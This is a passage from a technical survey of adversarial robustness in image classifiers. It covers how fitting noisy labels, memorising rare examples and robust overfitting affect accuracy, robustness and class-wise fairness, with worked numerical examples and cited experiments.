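The theorem also limits the distance between the Bayes classifier and the best robust rule, not the error rate, and for rare patterns a large distance can come with a small change in error. In the rare-cluster example, the Bayes classifier assigns a small region around −5 to class B. At a budget of 0.5, the best robust rule does not, and the nearest region it assigns to B begins near 0. The two rules are therefore about 5 apart, ten times the budget, which the theorem permits only because its constant depends on the distribution. The clean error rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but nearly all of that increase falls on the rare cluster, whose members the robust rule always misclassifies.

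## Does fitting wrong labels make a network easy to attack?

Fitting wrong labels can make a network easy to attack even when its accuracy on clean test inputs is high. When over-fitting is benign, random test inputs almost never land in the tiny region that a wrong label affects, but an attacker can move an input there. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that, under some conditions, fitting wrong labels makes nearly every input vulnerable, even if the clean error is zero.

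### A few mistakes can expose every input

Suppose that every input has one true label and that each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The theorem assumes that much of the data lies in K balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs from only one class. Together the balls hold at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and each holds at least c₂/K. If the number of training examples satisfies

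n ≥ K/(η c₂) × ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ.

With this many examples, every ball very probably contains a mislabelled training example, and the classifier reproduces its wrong label. Any other input in the same ball is at most 2ρ away, so an attacker can move it onto that example.

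If ten equally likely balls cover all the data, with η = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 1,000 × ln 200, or about 5,300 examples. About 53 of them have wrong labels, roughly five per ball, and the chance that a particular ball has none is about 0.5%. A classifier that is wrong only at those 53 points has a clean error of zero and a robust error of 100%.

### Experiments with added noise

Sanyal's group tested this on a simplified version of MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to copies of one image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. With weak pixel noise, the copies were too alike for the network to fit the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. The network fitted every label when the pixel noise was strong, and it became easy to attack. At one pixel-noise level, the clean error stayed near zero over a range of label-noise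 rates (η) while the robust error rose sharply.

Most of the successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal feature space. Attacks also succeeded much less often early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. Both observations match the proof.

On the full MNIST data, random labels raised the robust error much faster than the clean error. The group also added wrong labels to CIFAR-10, where the robust error reached about 80% at a budget of 0.004 (roughly 1/255) with 10% label noise, and at a budget of only 0.001 with 70% noise (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022, *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*). The standard CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues attacked had a robust error of 34% at 1/255 without added noise, although its design may have differed.

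### Why the theorem does not explain the photographs

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that an attacker limited to the usual perturbation size can almost never turn a CIFAR-10 test image into a mislabelled training image. So if fitting wrong labels makes photographs easier to attack, the network must be giving each wrong label to images far from the mislabelled one.

Paleka and Sanyal reached a similar conclusion through a more general theorem, which drops the assumption that each ball contains only one class. Take any bounded region that holds a share μ of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If

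n ≥ 8N/(μη) × ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least μ/4 at budget ε. For the ten balls in the earlier example, this takes about 48,000 examples and guarantees a robust error of only 25%, which is the price of the weaker assumptions.

For images, N can be extremely large. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering all possible MNIST images at a budget of 0.2 would require 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, but the experiment used 50,000. The theorem could match the CIFAR-10 results only if the photographs varied in fewer than two dimensions.

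A better proof would not solve this problem without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ examples and remain almost perfectly robust to small changes in the input, whatever the rate of label noise. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion examples. This is possible because the training points are so far apart that an attacker can hardly ever reach a mislabelled one.

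Their proposed explanation is that, if real data lie close to a thin sheet within the space of all inputs, a network might confine a wrong label to a narrow patch on the sheet but let it spread widely just above or below. An attacker would then need only a small step off the sheet to reach the wrong label. They saw this in a small network trained on 50 points in three dimensions, with almost no variation in the third dimension and 10% of the labels flipped. Moving a point by 0.04 in the third dimension could change the predicted class almost anywhere on the sheet, while circles of that radius around the mislabelled points covered only a small part of it. The pattern appeared in all three runs, but a network trained on 50 artificial points is weak evidence about networks trained on photographs.

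### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

The experiments so far used randomly chosen wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal showed that these are close to the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which examples to mislabel. With twice the perturbation budget and a logarithmic factor more training data, random label noise guarantees at least half the robust error that the adversary can guarantee.

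People tend to mislabel unusual images. To measure how such mistakes affect robustness, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by majority vote among three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The researchers trained networks to fit all of these labels, then compared them with networks trained on the original labels and networks trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. Random errors reduced robustness more than human mistakes did on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

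The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than average, which suggests that many of them belong to the tail. Wrong labels in the tail expose fewer inputs to attack, as a simple example shows. Suppose that half of all inputs come from ten common groups and the other half from 100,000 rare ones, and that an attacker can move an input anywhere within its own group but no further. Among 10,000 training examples, 100 have wrong labels. If these are spread at random, about 50 fall in the common groups, around five in each, and nearly half of all inputs become vulnerable. If all 100 fall in rare groups, at most 100 of those groups become vulnerable, or 0.05% of inputs.

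This weakens the case that ordinary labelling mistakes cause much of the fragility of networks trained on standard benchmarks. But Sanyal and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately insert wrong labels into a data set to make models vulnerable without lowering their test accuracy.

### Benign over-fitting under attack

In linear regression, researchers can calculate the harm exactly. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies minimum-norm regression on noisy training data.

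The earlier regression example, with one strong feature, 10,000 weak ones and n = 100 training examples, shows how fitting noisy labels can make a model easy to attack. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, absorbing it in the weak features adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error on clean inputs. But the fitted weights on those features then have a length of about √(nσ²), or 5, whereas the true weight vector has length 1. An attacker who moves an input a Euclidean distance of 0.1 along the fitted weights changes the prediction by about 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for the true rule.

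Hao and Zhang proved that, under the conditions for benign over-fitting, the extra clean error tends to zero as the training set grows, while the error under attack grows without limit. This result requires the noise variance to be large compared with the total variance of the weak features divided by n, which is 0.01 in the example. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cites an earlier result that minimum-norm regression has a higher error under attack than regularised versions.

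If the training outputs contain no noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and cannot be longer than them, so the fit remains robust. Hao and Zhang therefore attribute the vulnerability to fitting noise rather than to interpolation itself.

Penalising large weights makes the fit less sensitive to attack. But Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions, any penalty strong enough to keep the error under attack bounded also slows the fall in clean error. This result applies only to that kind of penalty. If the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, keeping only the few strongest directions can make the fit both accurate and robust. In the example, deleting the weak features would achieve both.

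The vulnerability result also extends to wide two-layer networks whose parameters barely move during training. Practical networks usually change more, so the extension applies to them only loosely.

### When fitting noise leaves a classifier robust

Fitting noise does not always have this effect in classification. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, analysed two classes centred at μ and −μ in very high dimensions. They proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every wrong label and still come close to the lowest possible clean and robust error. The proof assumes that few labels are wrong, that the classes are far enough apart, and that the perturbation budget is smaller than the margin between the training examples of the two classes.

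In their experiments, the classifiers fitted all 50 training labels, despite 10% label noise. When the length of μ grew fast enough with the number of dimensions, both errors fell towards 10%, which was the lowest possible error because the test labels had the same noise.

This does not contradict Sanyal's theorem, because such high-dimensional data are not concentrated in a modest number of small balls. The attacks, which had a Euclidean budget of 0.1, were also weak compared with the distance between the classes. For 10,000 dimensions and one of the tested scalings, μ has a length of about 16, and a rough calculation puts the average new input about 8 units from the fitted boundary. Hao and Zhang consider the result consistent with theirs because it requires a low noise level. Another difference is that a regression error grows with every shift in the output, whereas a classifier's answer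 changes only if the input crosses the boundary.

Other results associate closer fitting with more robustness. In *Robustness to adversarial examples can be improved with overfitting*, Deniz, Pedraza and colleagues (2020) found that networks that fitted their training samples more closely were harder to fool, and they attributed adversarial examples to regularisation that has harmful local effects. *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples* reports the same pattern on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10 when training continued while the gap between training and validation performance kept growing.

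These experiments did not isolate wrong labels, so they are mainly evidence about close fitting in general. They also need attacks that do not depend on the size of a network's outputs, because longer training often makes those outputs larger, which can weaken an attack without moving the decision boundary. By contrast, Arpit and colleagues found that fitting random labels made networks more sensitive to tiny changes. Closer fitting may therefore help or hurt robustness, depending on what is left to fit.

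### What robust training leaves unfitted

If fitting wrong labels reduces robustness, adversarial training should discourage it. Sanyal and colleagues examined the training errors of robust networks and found several wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. Networks with standard training had fitted these labels, but networks trained with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES had not. A search among training errors cannot find wrong labels that the robust networks had fitted, so this does not show how many they left unfitted.

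The researchers randomised the labels of 15% of MNIST. A network with standard training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had randomised labels. But if the training set had the usual 60,000 images, about 8,100 labels would have been wrong, since a tenth of random labels are correct by chance. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted roughly seven out of eight wrong labels.

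Robust training also left some rare but correctly labelled images unfitted. The CIFAR-10 training images that only the robust network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than average. Some test images that the robust network misclassified closely resembled training images it also misclassified, and a network with standard training classified both correctly. This agrees with Feldman's theory and explains part of the lower clean accuracy of robust networks.

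It probably explains only a small part at larger budgets. The same paper gives these clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks trained with different Euclidean budgets:

| Training budget | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.7 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.5 points |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.4 points |

If a network only stopped memorising rare examples, its training accuracy would fall much more than its test accuracy, because every training image it fails to fit counts as an error but affects only a few test images. Here, training and test accuracy fell by almost the same amount. The gap between them approximates the average memorisation score, so these networks seem to have memorised nearly as much as before and lost accuracy for other reasons.

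### Wrong labels and rare correct ones

Robust training can leave both mislabelled examples and rare, correctly labelled ones unfitted, but fitting them affects robustness differently. In Sanyal's theorem, fitting a wrong label is dangerous because many inputs of another class surround the mislabelled example. A rare, correctly labelled example is surrounded in this way only where the classes are within the attacker's reach of each other, as they are at the rare cluster near −5 in the opening example.

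If a rare example has no examples of other classes nearby, a classifier can assign its label to a wide region around it without making other examples easier to attack. The distances Yang and colleagues measured leave enough room for this around every CIFAR-10 training image, however unusual. The theorems about label noise therefore give no reason to think that fitting such images makes a network easy to attack.

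Actual networks may still draw the boundary too close to the data. Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks on a plane covered with circles of different sizes, each belonging to one class. Standard training classified every circle correctly but put the boundary very close to many of them. Adversarial training did not fit the smallest circles and put the boundary farther from the rest. The small circles had correct labels and did not overlap with the others, so a better boundary could have included them.

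### Why networks stay fragile with correct labels

The networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on generated images were easy to attack even though the training data had almost no wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues agree that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They propose that networks are also vulnerable because standard training tends to produce decision boundaries that are simpler than robustness requires.

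In their example, class A occupies circles centred on the grid points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and class B occupies circles centred on (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. A straight diagonal line separates the classes perfectly, but it passes only 0.354 from each centre. Another rule rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number and checks whether their sum is even or odd. Its boundary looks like a staircase and stays at least 0.5 from each centre.

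If the circles have a radius of 0.34, the line leaves a gap of 0.014 and the staircase leaves a gap of 0.16. Both rules have zero clean error. An attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 can make the line misclassify about 7% of inputs and the staircase none. The staircase's family of rules has a lower VC dimension than the family of straight lines, even though the staircase looks more complicated. A learner that represented the inputs by whether their rounded coordinates add up to an even number would find the staircase easily.

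Representation also affects whether a learner can fit wrong labels. In a related construction, the data lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number add up to an odd number. A learner that uses those digits must give every point in an interval the same answer, so it cannot fit the wrong labels. It follows the majority instead and is perfectly accurate and robust. A learner that builds its answer from arbitrary intervals can fit each wrong label with a tiny interval of its own. Its clean error can still be zero, but its robust error is at least 10%.

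Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on photographs from CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into broader categories. They trained one network on the broad categories and another on the detailed classes, then added up the second network's outputs within each category. The second network had a lower robust error at every perturbation size they tried, without any adversarial training. More detailed labels therefore seem to help a network learn better features, although they also give it more information about each image.

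Superposition, the overlap between features described earlier, can also make a network easy to attack even when all the labels are correct. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of overlap in artificial tasks and found that overlap was enough to create adversarial examples.

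## What happens to rare examples when a network is trained to resist attack?

Robust networks leave some odd training examples unfitted, but with enough capacity and training time they fit nearly all of them, even under attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that such a close fit does much more harm in adversarial training than in standard training, where it usually does little. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its error on attacked test images (the robust test error). This error fell to 43.2% shortly after 100 epochs (passes through the training set), when they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. The network then kept improving on attacked training images, but its robust test error rose to 51.4%. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four data sets they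 tried.

| Data and budget | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, maximum norm 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The lowest errors slightly understate the true error, because the researchers used the test set to choose the best point in training. The final ImageNet error also varied by about 9 points over the last five epochs.

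Textbooks had predicted this pattern for flexible models in general, but standard training had seemed to avoid it. Robust error follows a double-descent curve as networks grow, but larger networks still show the late rise during training. Rice and colleagues compared several remedies with early stopping, which means keeping the network as it was when its robust error on held-out images was lowest. Weight penalties, data augmentation and gentler learning-rate schedules did not work clearly better, though adding unlabelled images sometimes did. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training matched the 43.4% robust error originally reported for TRADES. The robust error of TRADES itself rose to 50.6% when Rice's group trained it to the end.

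Robust over-fitting also depends on how much the attacker may change each image. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255 and saw no robust over-fitting when the limit was small.

### Rare and typical images under attack

On the textbook account, a close fit does harm because the model fits noise and oddities. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, tested whether rare examples play this part. They used memorisation and influence scores from standard training to sort the CIFAR-100 images:

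- Atypical training images have a memorisation score above 0.15. About 40% of the training set qualifies.
- Atypical test images are those on which at least one atypical training image has an influence above 0.15.
- Typical training images have a memorisation score below 0.02.
- Typical test images depend on no atypical training image (no influence above 0.02), and standard networks label them correctly at least 80% of the time.

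Xu's group then trained two networks adversarially at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both learned to label nearly all the atypical training images correctly, and the larger one did so even under attack. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training. Memorising a rare image therefore helped the networks classify similar new images, as Feldman's theory predicts, but hardly helped once an attacker had altered those images.

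The next table shows clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it for ResNet-18, the smaller network. Accuracy is highest in the last epochs, when robust over-fitting has set in.

| Method | All test images | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, most robust moment | 56.9% / 27.4% | 90.6% / 59.0% | 29.5% / 7.7% |
| Adversarial training, most accurate moment | 57.8% / 21.9% | 88.3% / 51.0% | 40.1% / 8.3% |
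| TRADES | 56.6% / 26.9% | 88.9% / 57.1% | 37.3% / 10.9% |
| Benign Adversarial Training (α = 1) | 59.5% / 27.3% | 92.3% / 58.8% | 36.3% / 8.7% |
| Benign Adversarial Training (α = 2) | 59.3% / 27.4% | 92.3% / 60.3% | 33.1% / 7.4% |

Late in training, the network's clean accuracy on atypical images rose by 10.6 points, while its robust accuracy on typical images fell by 8 points. When the network was most accurate, an attacker could make it misclassify about four in five of the atypical images it had labelled correctly, and about two in five of the typical ones.

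Xu and colleagues suggest that failure on atypical images could be an important reason for poor overall robustness, since these images make up 40% of the training set. But they probably make up much less of the test set. Using the same influence threshold, Feldman and Zhang found only 888 affected test images, about 9% of the total. If Xu's set of atypical test images is about as large, raising robust accuracy on it from 10% to 50% would raise overall robust accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

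The loss of accuracy on typical images could matter more. To measure it, Xu's group adversarially trained networks on all the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. ResNet-18 ended training with 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when it saw no atypical images, but 85% and 44% when it saw all of them, despite having far more training data. Adding atypical images caused no such loss under standard training.

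This comparison probably overstates the damage, because the typical test set excludes by design the images that atypical training examples help with, and because the figures come from the end of training. The early-stopped network in the table also trained on every atypical image, but it scored 90.6% and 59.0% on typical images and was more robust than the network that trained to the end without seeing any atypical images. Having rare images in the training set seems to do much less harm than fitting them closely.

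### Why rare images might do harm

Xu and colleagues attribute the low robustness of atypical images to the small number of examples in each rare group, since earlier theory had suggested that a network needs more data to classify robustly than to classify accurately.

They blame the harm to typical images on rare images that resemble another class. For example, one plate in CIFAR-100 closely resembles an apple. A standard network could fit the label "plate" using fine detail that no apple shares. Adversarial training discourages this because an attacker could reverse such detail. The network therefore has to connect "plate" with visible features that apples also have, which makes it worse at telling apples and plates apart.

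The direct evidence for this is weak. The researchers report that the average cosine distance between the internal features of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added all the atypical images. A smaller distance would mean the classes became more alike, but the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a drop in similarity would mean the classes became less alike.

Their remedy, Benign Adversarial Training, reduces the influence of such misleading images and keeps the other rare ones. For each attacked training image it computes a poisoning score q, the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class. If the image has a high memorisation score and the network currently misclassifies it, the method multiplies its loss by

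w = exp(−αq)

With α = 2, a plate that the network classifies as an apple with 90% probability counts about 17% as much as an ordinary image, while a rare image whose leading wrong class has a probability of 20% counts 67% as much. A second term in the loss pulls the internal features of typical images together within each class and pushes different classes apart.

On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy by about 2.5 points over early stopping and left robust accuracy unchanged. On 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.4%, with little change in robust accuracy. The method therefore more than recovers the overall clean accuracy lost to early stopping. However, it does not make the network robust on atypical images, where robust accuracy stayed below 11% on both data sets.

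### Labels that are too certain

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, repeated the random-label experiment under attack, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images with completely random labels. The same network failed to fit them with ordinary adversarial training, so the obstacle must lie in the training method, not the network's capacity.

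With TRADES, the network began to fit the unmodified images during the first 25 epochs, before it showed any robustness. Ordinary adversarial training uses only attacked images, and the gradient of its loss can change abruptly after a small update to the parameters. Dong's group confirmed this explanation by starting with the loss on unmodified images and gradually replacing it with the loss on attacked ones. With this change, ordinary adversarial training also fitted the random labels.

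Dong and colleagues also propose a cause of robust over-fitting that does not require wrong labels. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which give one class a probability of 100% and the others zero. Suppose two equally common classes have means −2 and +2 and standard deviation 1. An input at 0.5 belongs to the upper class with a probability of 88%. If an attacker moves it to 0, the probability falls to 50%, but the training label stays at 100%. Moving an input from 2 to 1.5 leaves the probability at 99.8%. Attacks therefore make one-hot labels greatly overstate the probability near the boundary between the classes, but have little effect on the labels' accuracy elsewhere.

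A network that memorises such labels learns to make over-confident predictions. Dong's group added a penalty on these predictions, which removed most of the robust over-fitting across several data sets and network designs. The argument also applies to the plate that resembles an apple. Its label is correct, but its attacked version may lie very close to the apple class.

### Why attack affects hard examples most

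Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, worked out why the same attack matters more for some examples than for others. They measure an example's difficulty by the size of its loss gradient, which determines how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. In a linear classifier with a logistic output σ, an example x at distance d from the boundary, on the correct side, has a gradient of size

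(1 − σ(d)) × ‖x‖

Without the factor ‖x‖, the gradient is 0.27 for a hard example at distance 1 from the boundary and 0.007 for an easy one at distance 5. An attack that moves both examples 1 unit towards the boundary raises the first to 0.50 and the second to only 0.018. The paper proves that an attack widens the difference whenever its budget is smaller than the average of the two distances and the hard example has the larger gradient to begin with.

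Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. Here Lee and colleagues called an image hard if networks misclassified it at many points during training. As the budget grew, errors on the 10,000 hardest training images became much larger, while errors on the 10,000 easiest barely changed. After the learning rate was cut, accuracy on the attacked hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall. The network had already fitted the easy images by then.

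The researchers next trained networks without the easiest or the hardest images, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Training on the hard images raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. This small trade-off comes entirely from which examples the network trains on, and it depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 2/255, removing the hardest tenth of the images lowered both accuracies.

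Standard networks reached 77.6% clean accuracy when trained on only the 10,000 hardest images, and 78.5% when trained on only the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy on the easy set, but only 19.9% and 8.7% on the hard set, where guessing would give 10%. The hard images clearly contain useful patterns, but a network can hardly learn to use them during adversarial training.

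Lee and colleagues explain this by assuming that hard images contain only non-robust features and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable in the training image but not in new ones. A network that relies on this feature gives less weight to the robust features of ordinary images. Their theorems about falling robust accuracy follow almost directly from that assumption, so the experiments are better evidence. In one experiment, networks trained without the 5,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of about 0% on them, but this is less informative than it looks because the researchers had selected images that networks tend to get wrong.

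### Smoothing labels by difficulty

Removing hard images lowers clean accuracy, and the best number to remove depends on the data and the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore kept every image and softened the labels of the hard ones. Label smoothing gives the correct class a probability λ below 100% and divides the rest equally among the other classes. They set λ for each training image by counting how often the network misclassifies the unmodified image during the first 90 epochs. The easiest image keeps λ = 1, the hardest gets a chosen minimum, and the others fall in between in proportion to their difficulty. If the minimum is 0.8, an image halfway up the scale gets 0.9.

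The table compares robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack at 8/255. Equal smoothing uses the same average λ for every image.

| Data | Adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Equal smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

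Smoothing by difficulty did best on all four data sets, and its clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of ordinary adversarial training. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, smoothing by difficulty reached 54.0%, compared with 52.8% for the method from Dong's group. Measuring these gains requires strong attacks, since the gain on SVHN was 24 points under ordinary projected gradient descent but 7 under the stronger attack.

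### Harmful examples or too few of them?

The success of smoothing suggests that hard examples can help if the network does not fit them too firmly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images produced no robust overfitting, training on a random 10,000 produced some, and training on the hardest 10,000 failed. But when they started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the harder images improved robustness as long as they stopped training early. In the journal version, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) recommend using training examples adaptively.

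Yu and colleagues found evidence that seems to point the other way. Robust over-fitting still occurred when they removed the images with the largest losses just before it normally begins, but it disappeared when they removed images with small losses instead. Most of the damage came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate was cut. They argue that attacks on these images have become too weak for the network to learn anything from them, and report that keeping every image's loss above a minimum prevents the over-fitting.

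The findings conflict partly because Lee's and Yu's groups measure difficulty at different times. An image that the network fits only after 100 epochs is hard by Lee's measure but then has a small loss by Yu's. This difference does not explain why over-fitting continued without the large-loss images. Perhaps the network went on to over-fit the next hardest images. Xu's group also saw performance on typical images decline slightly late in training when the training set contained no atypical ones. Rare examples therefore probably make robust over-fitting worse but are not its only source.

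The remaining possibility is that rare examples are harmful only because the network has too few of them. A network trained on hundreds of apple-like plates might learn what separates them from apples. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images are consistent with this. But more data would not help with a group like the rare cluster near −5 in the opening example, which the best robust rule misclassifies even when the distribution is known.

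A decisive experiment would add many more images from the same rare groups and check whether the network becomes robust on those groups without performing worse on typical images. Xu, Lee, Liu and Yu instead removed, reweighted or relabelled the examples they had. The evidence supports the claim that closely fitting the one-hot labels of atypical examples under attack undermines robustness. This is narrower than the claim in Li and colleagues' 2025 survey that memorising atypical examples improves generalisation and fairness but undermines robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* proposes a method whose results are consistent with the narrower claim. It keeps the most vulnerable examples in training, regularises most strongly on them, and reportedly raises both clean and robust accuracy.

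### Which classes lose the most accuracy

Average accuracy can hide that adversarial training hurts some classes more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compared the easiest and hardest classes of CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised clean error far more on cats and dogs than on cars and ships, and it lowered robust error less on cats and dogs. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that these gaps arise even when every class has the same number of training images. Standard networks have them too, but adversarial training tends to widen them. According to *GF-Score* (2026), Benz's group showed that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes.

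These results concern whole classes, and a hard class is not the same as a rare pattern within a class. Accuracy on cats may drop because cats resemble dogs, because they vary more, or both.

Unequal class sizes cause further harm. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) analysed linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes, one R times as common as the other. One of their examples has 4 strong features, with means of 1 and −1 in the two classes, and 48 weak features, with means of 0.5 and −0.5. All features have a standard deviation of 1, R is 7.4, and the attacker can shift every feature by 0.75.

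1. Without an attacker, the 52 features together separate the classes almost perfectly, and the error is below 0.1% in both.
2. The attacker can reverse the weak features, so the best robust classifier ignores them. With equally common classes, this alone would raise the clean error to 2.3% in both.
3. The attacker also shrinks each strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.25. The remaining evidence is so weak that the classifier predicts the rare class only when the features favour it strongly.
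4. The clean error on the rare class reaches 50%, while on the common class it is about 0.003%. The overall error is only about 6%.

Hu and colleagues prove that robustness always widens the accuracy gap between unequal Gaussian classes. The result changes for a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme feature values far more often. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, but "tail" here refers to extreme values, not rare subpopulations. An extreme value fits both classes almost equally well, so it is never strong evidence for the rare one. If the imbalance is large enough, the best standard and robust linear classifiers both assign every input to the common class, so robustness doesn't change the gap. If the class means are far enough apart, robustness narrows the gap by lowering accuracy on the common class and raising it on the rare one.

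In experiments with unequal class sizes, adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between common and rare classes on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the effect grew with the imbalance, as in the Gaussian theory. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, it nearly disappeared when one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the standard network already misclassified nearly all of the rarer class. Hu and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is closer to the heavy-tailed case. But their CIFAR-10 network had only two layers, so a modern network might behave differently.

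Researchers have tried to spread the drop in accuracy more evenly across classes. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), the usual methods give weaker classes more weight in the loss or a different attack budget. Giving weak classes more weight can lower accuracy on the strong ones. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the attack for each class instead and reports gains of 5 to 10 points on the worst class.

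How adversarial training affects different groups of people depends on the measure of fairness. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) cites evidence that it worsened several fairness measures, but argues that it can leave an existing gap between groups unchanged. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, compares how often each group receives a favourable prediction, such as approval for a loan. Adversarial training is not designed to equalise these rates, so a classifier can become harder to fool and still approve one group less often than another.

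## Does the cost come from too little data, too small a model or the training method?

Adversarial training may fail on rare groups because it has too few examples of each. A similar shortage could explain why robust networks lose accuracy on images in general, and if so, more data should reduce the accuracy loss. If accurate robust rules are too complicated for current networks, larger networks should reduce it. If current training methods miss good solutions that the data and network allow, better methods should help. None of these changes would remove an accuracy loss that comes from overlapping classes or from useful patterns that an attacker can reverse.

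### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a learner needs to separate two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. Each input has d numbers, θ has length √d, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For a maximum-norm budget ε of up to 1/4, the number of examples needed for a robust error of 1% is about

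n ≈ ε²√d

up to a constant and a factor of log d. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 6 and ε is 0.25. A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights mislabels about 0.3% of new inputs. Its weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.9. The weighted sum favours the correct class by about 10,000 on average, but an attacker who shifts every input entry by 0.25 can change it by about 12,000, so the robust error is about 72%. Averaging five examples cancels much of the noise and reduces the average size of the weights to 2.3. The attacker can then change the sum by only about 5,700, and the robust error falls below 1%.

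In this example, robust learning takes about five times as many examples, and the ratio grows with the number of dimensions. With enough examples the weights approach θ, which is the best rule with or without an attacker, so a shortage of data is the only obstacle here.

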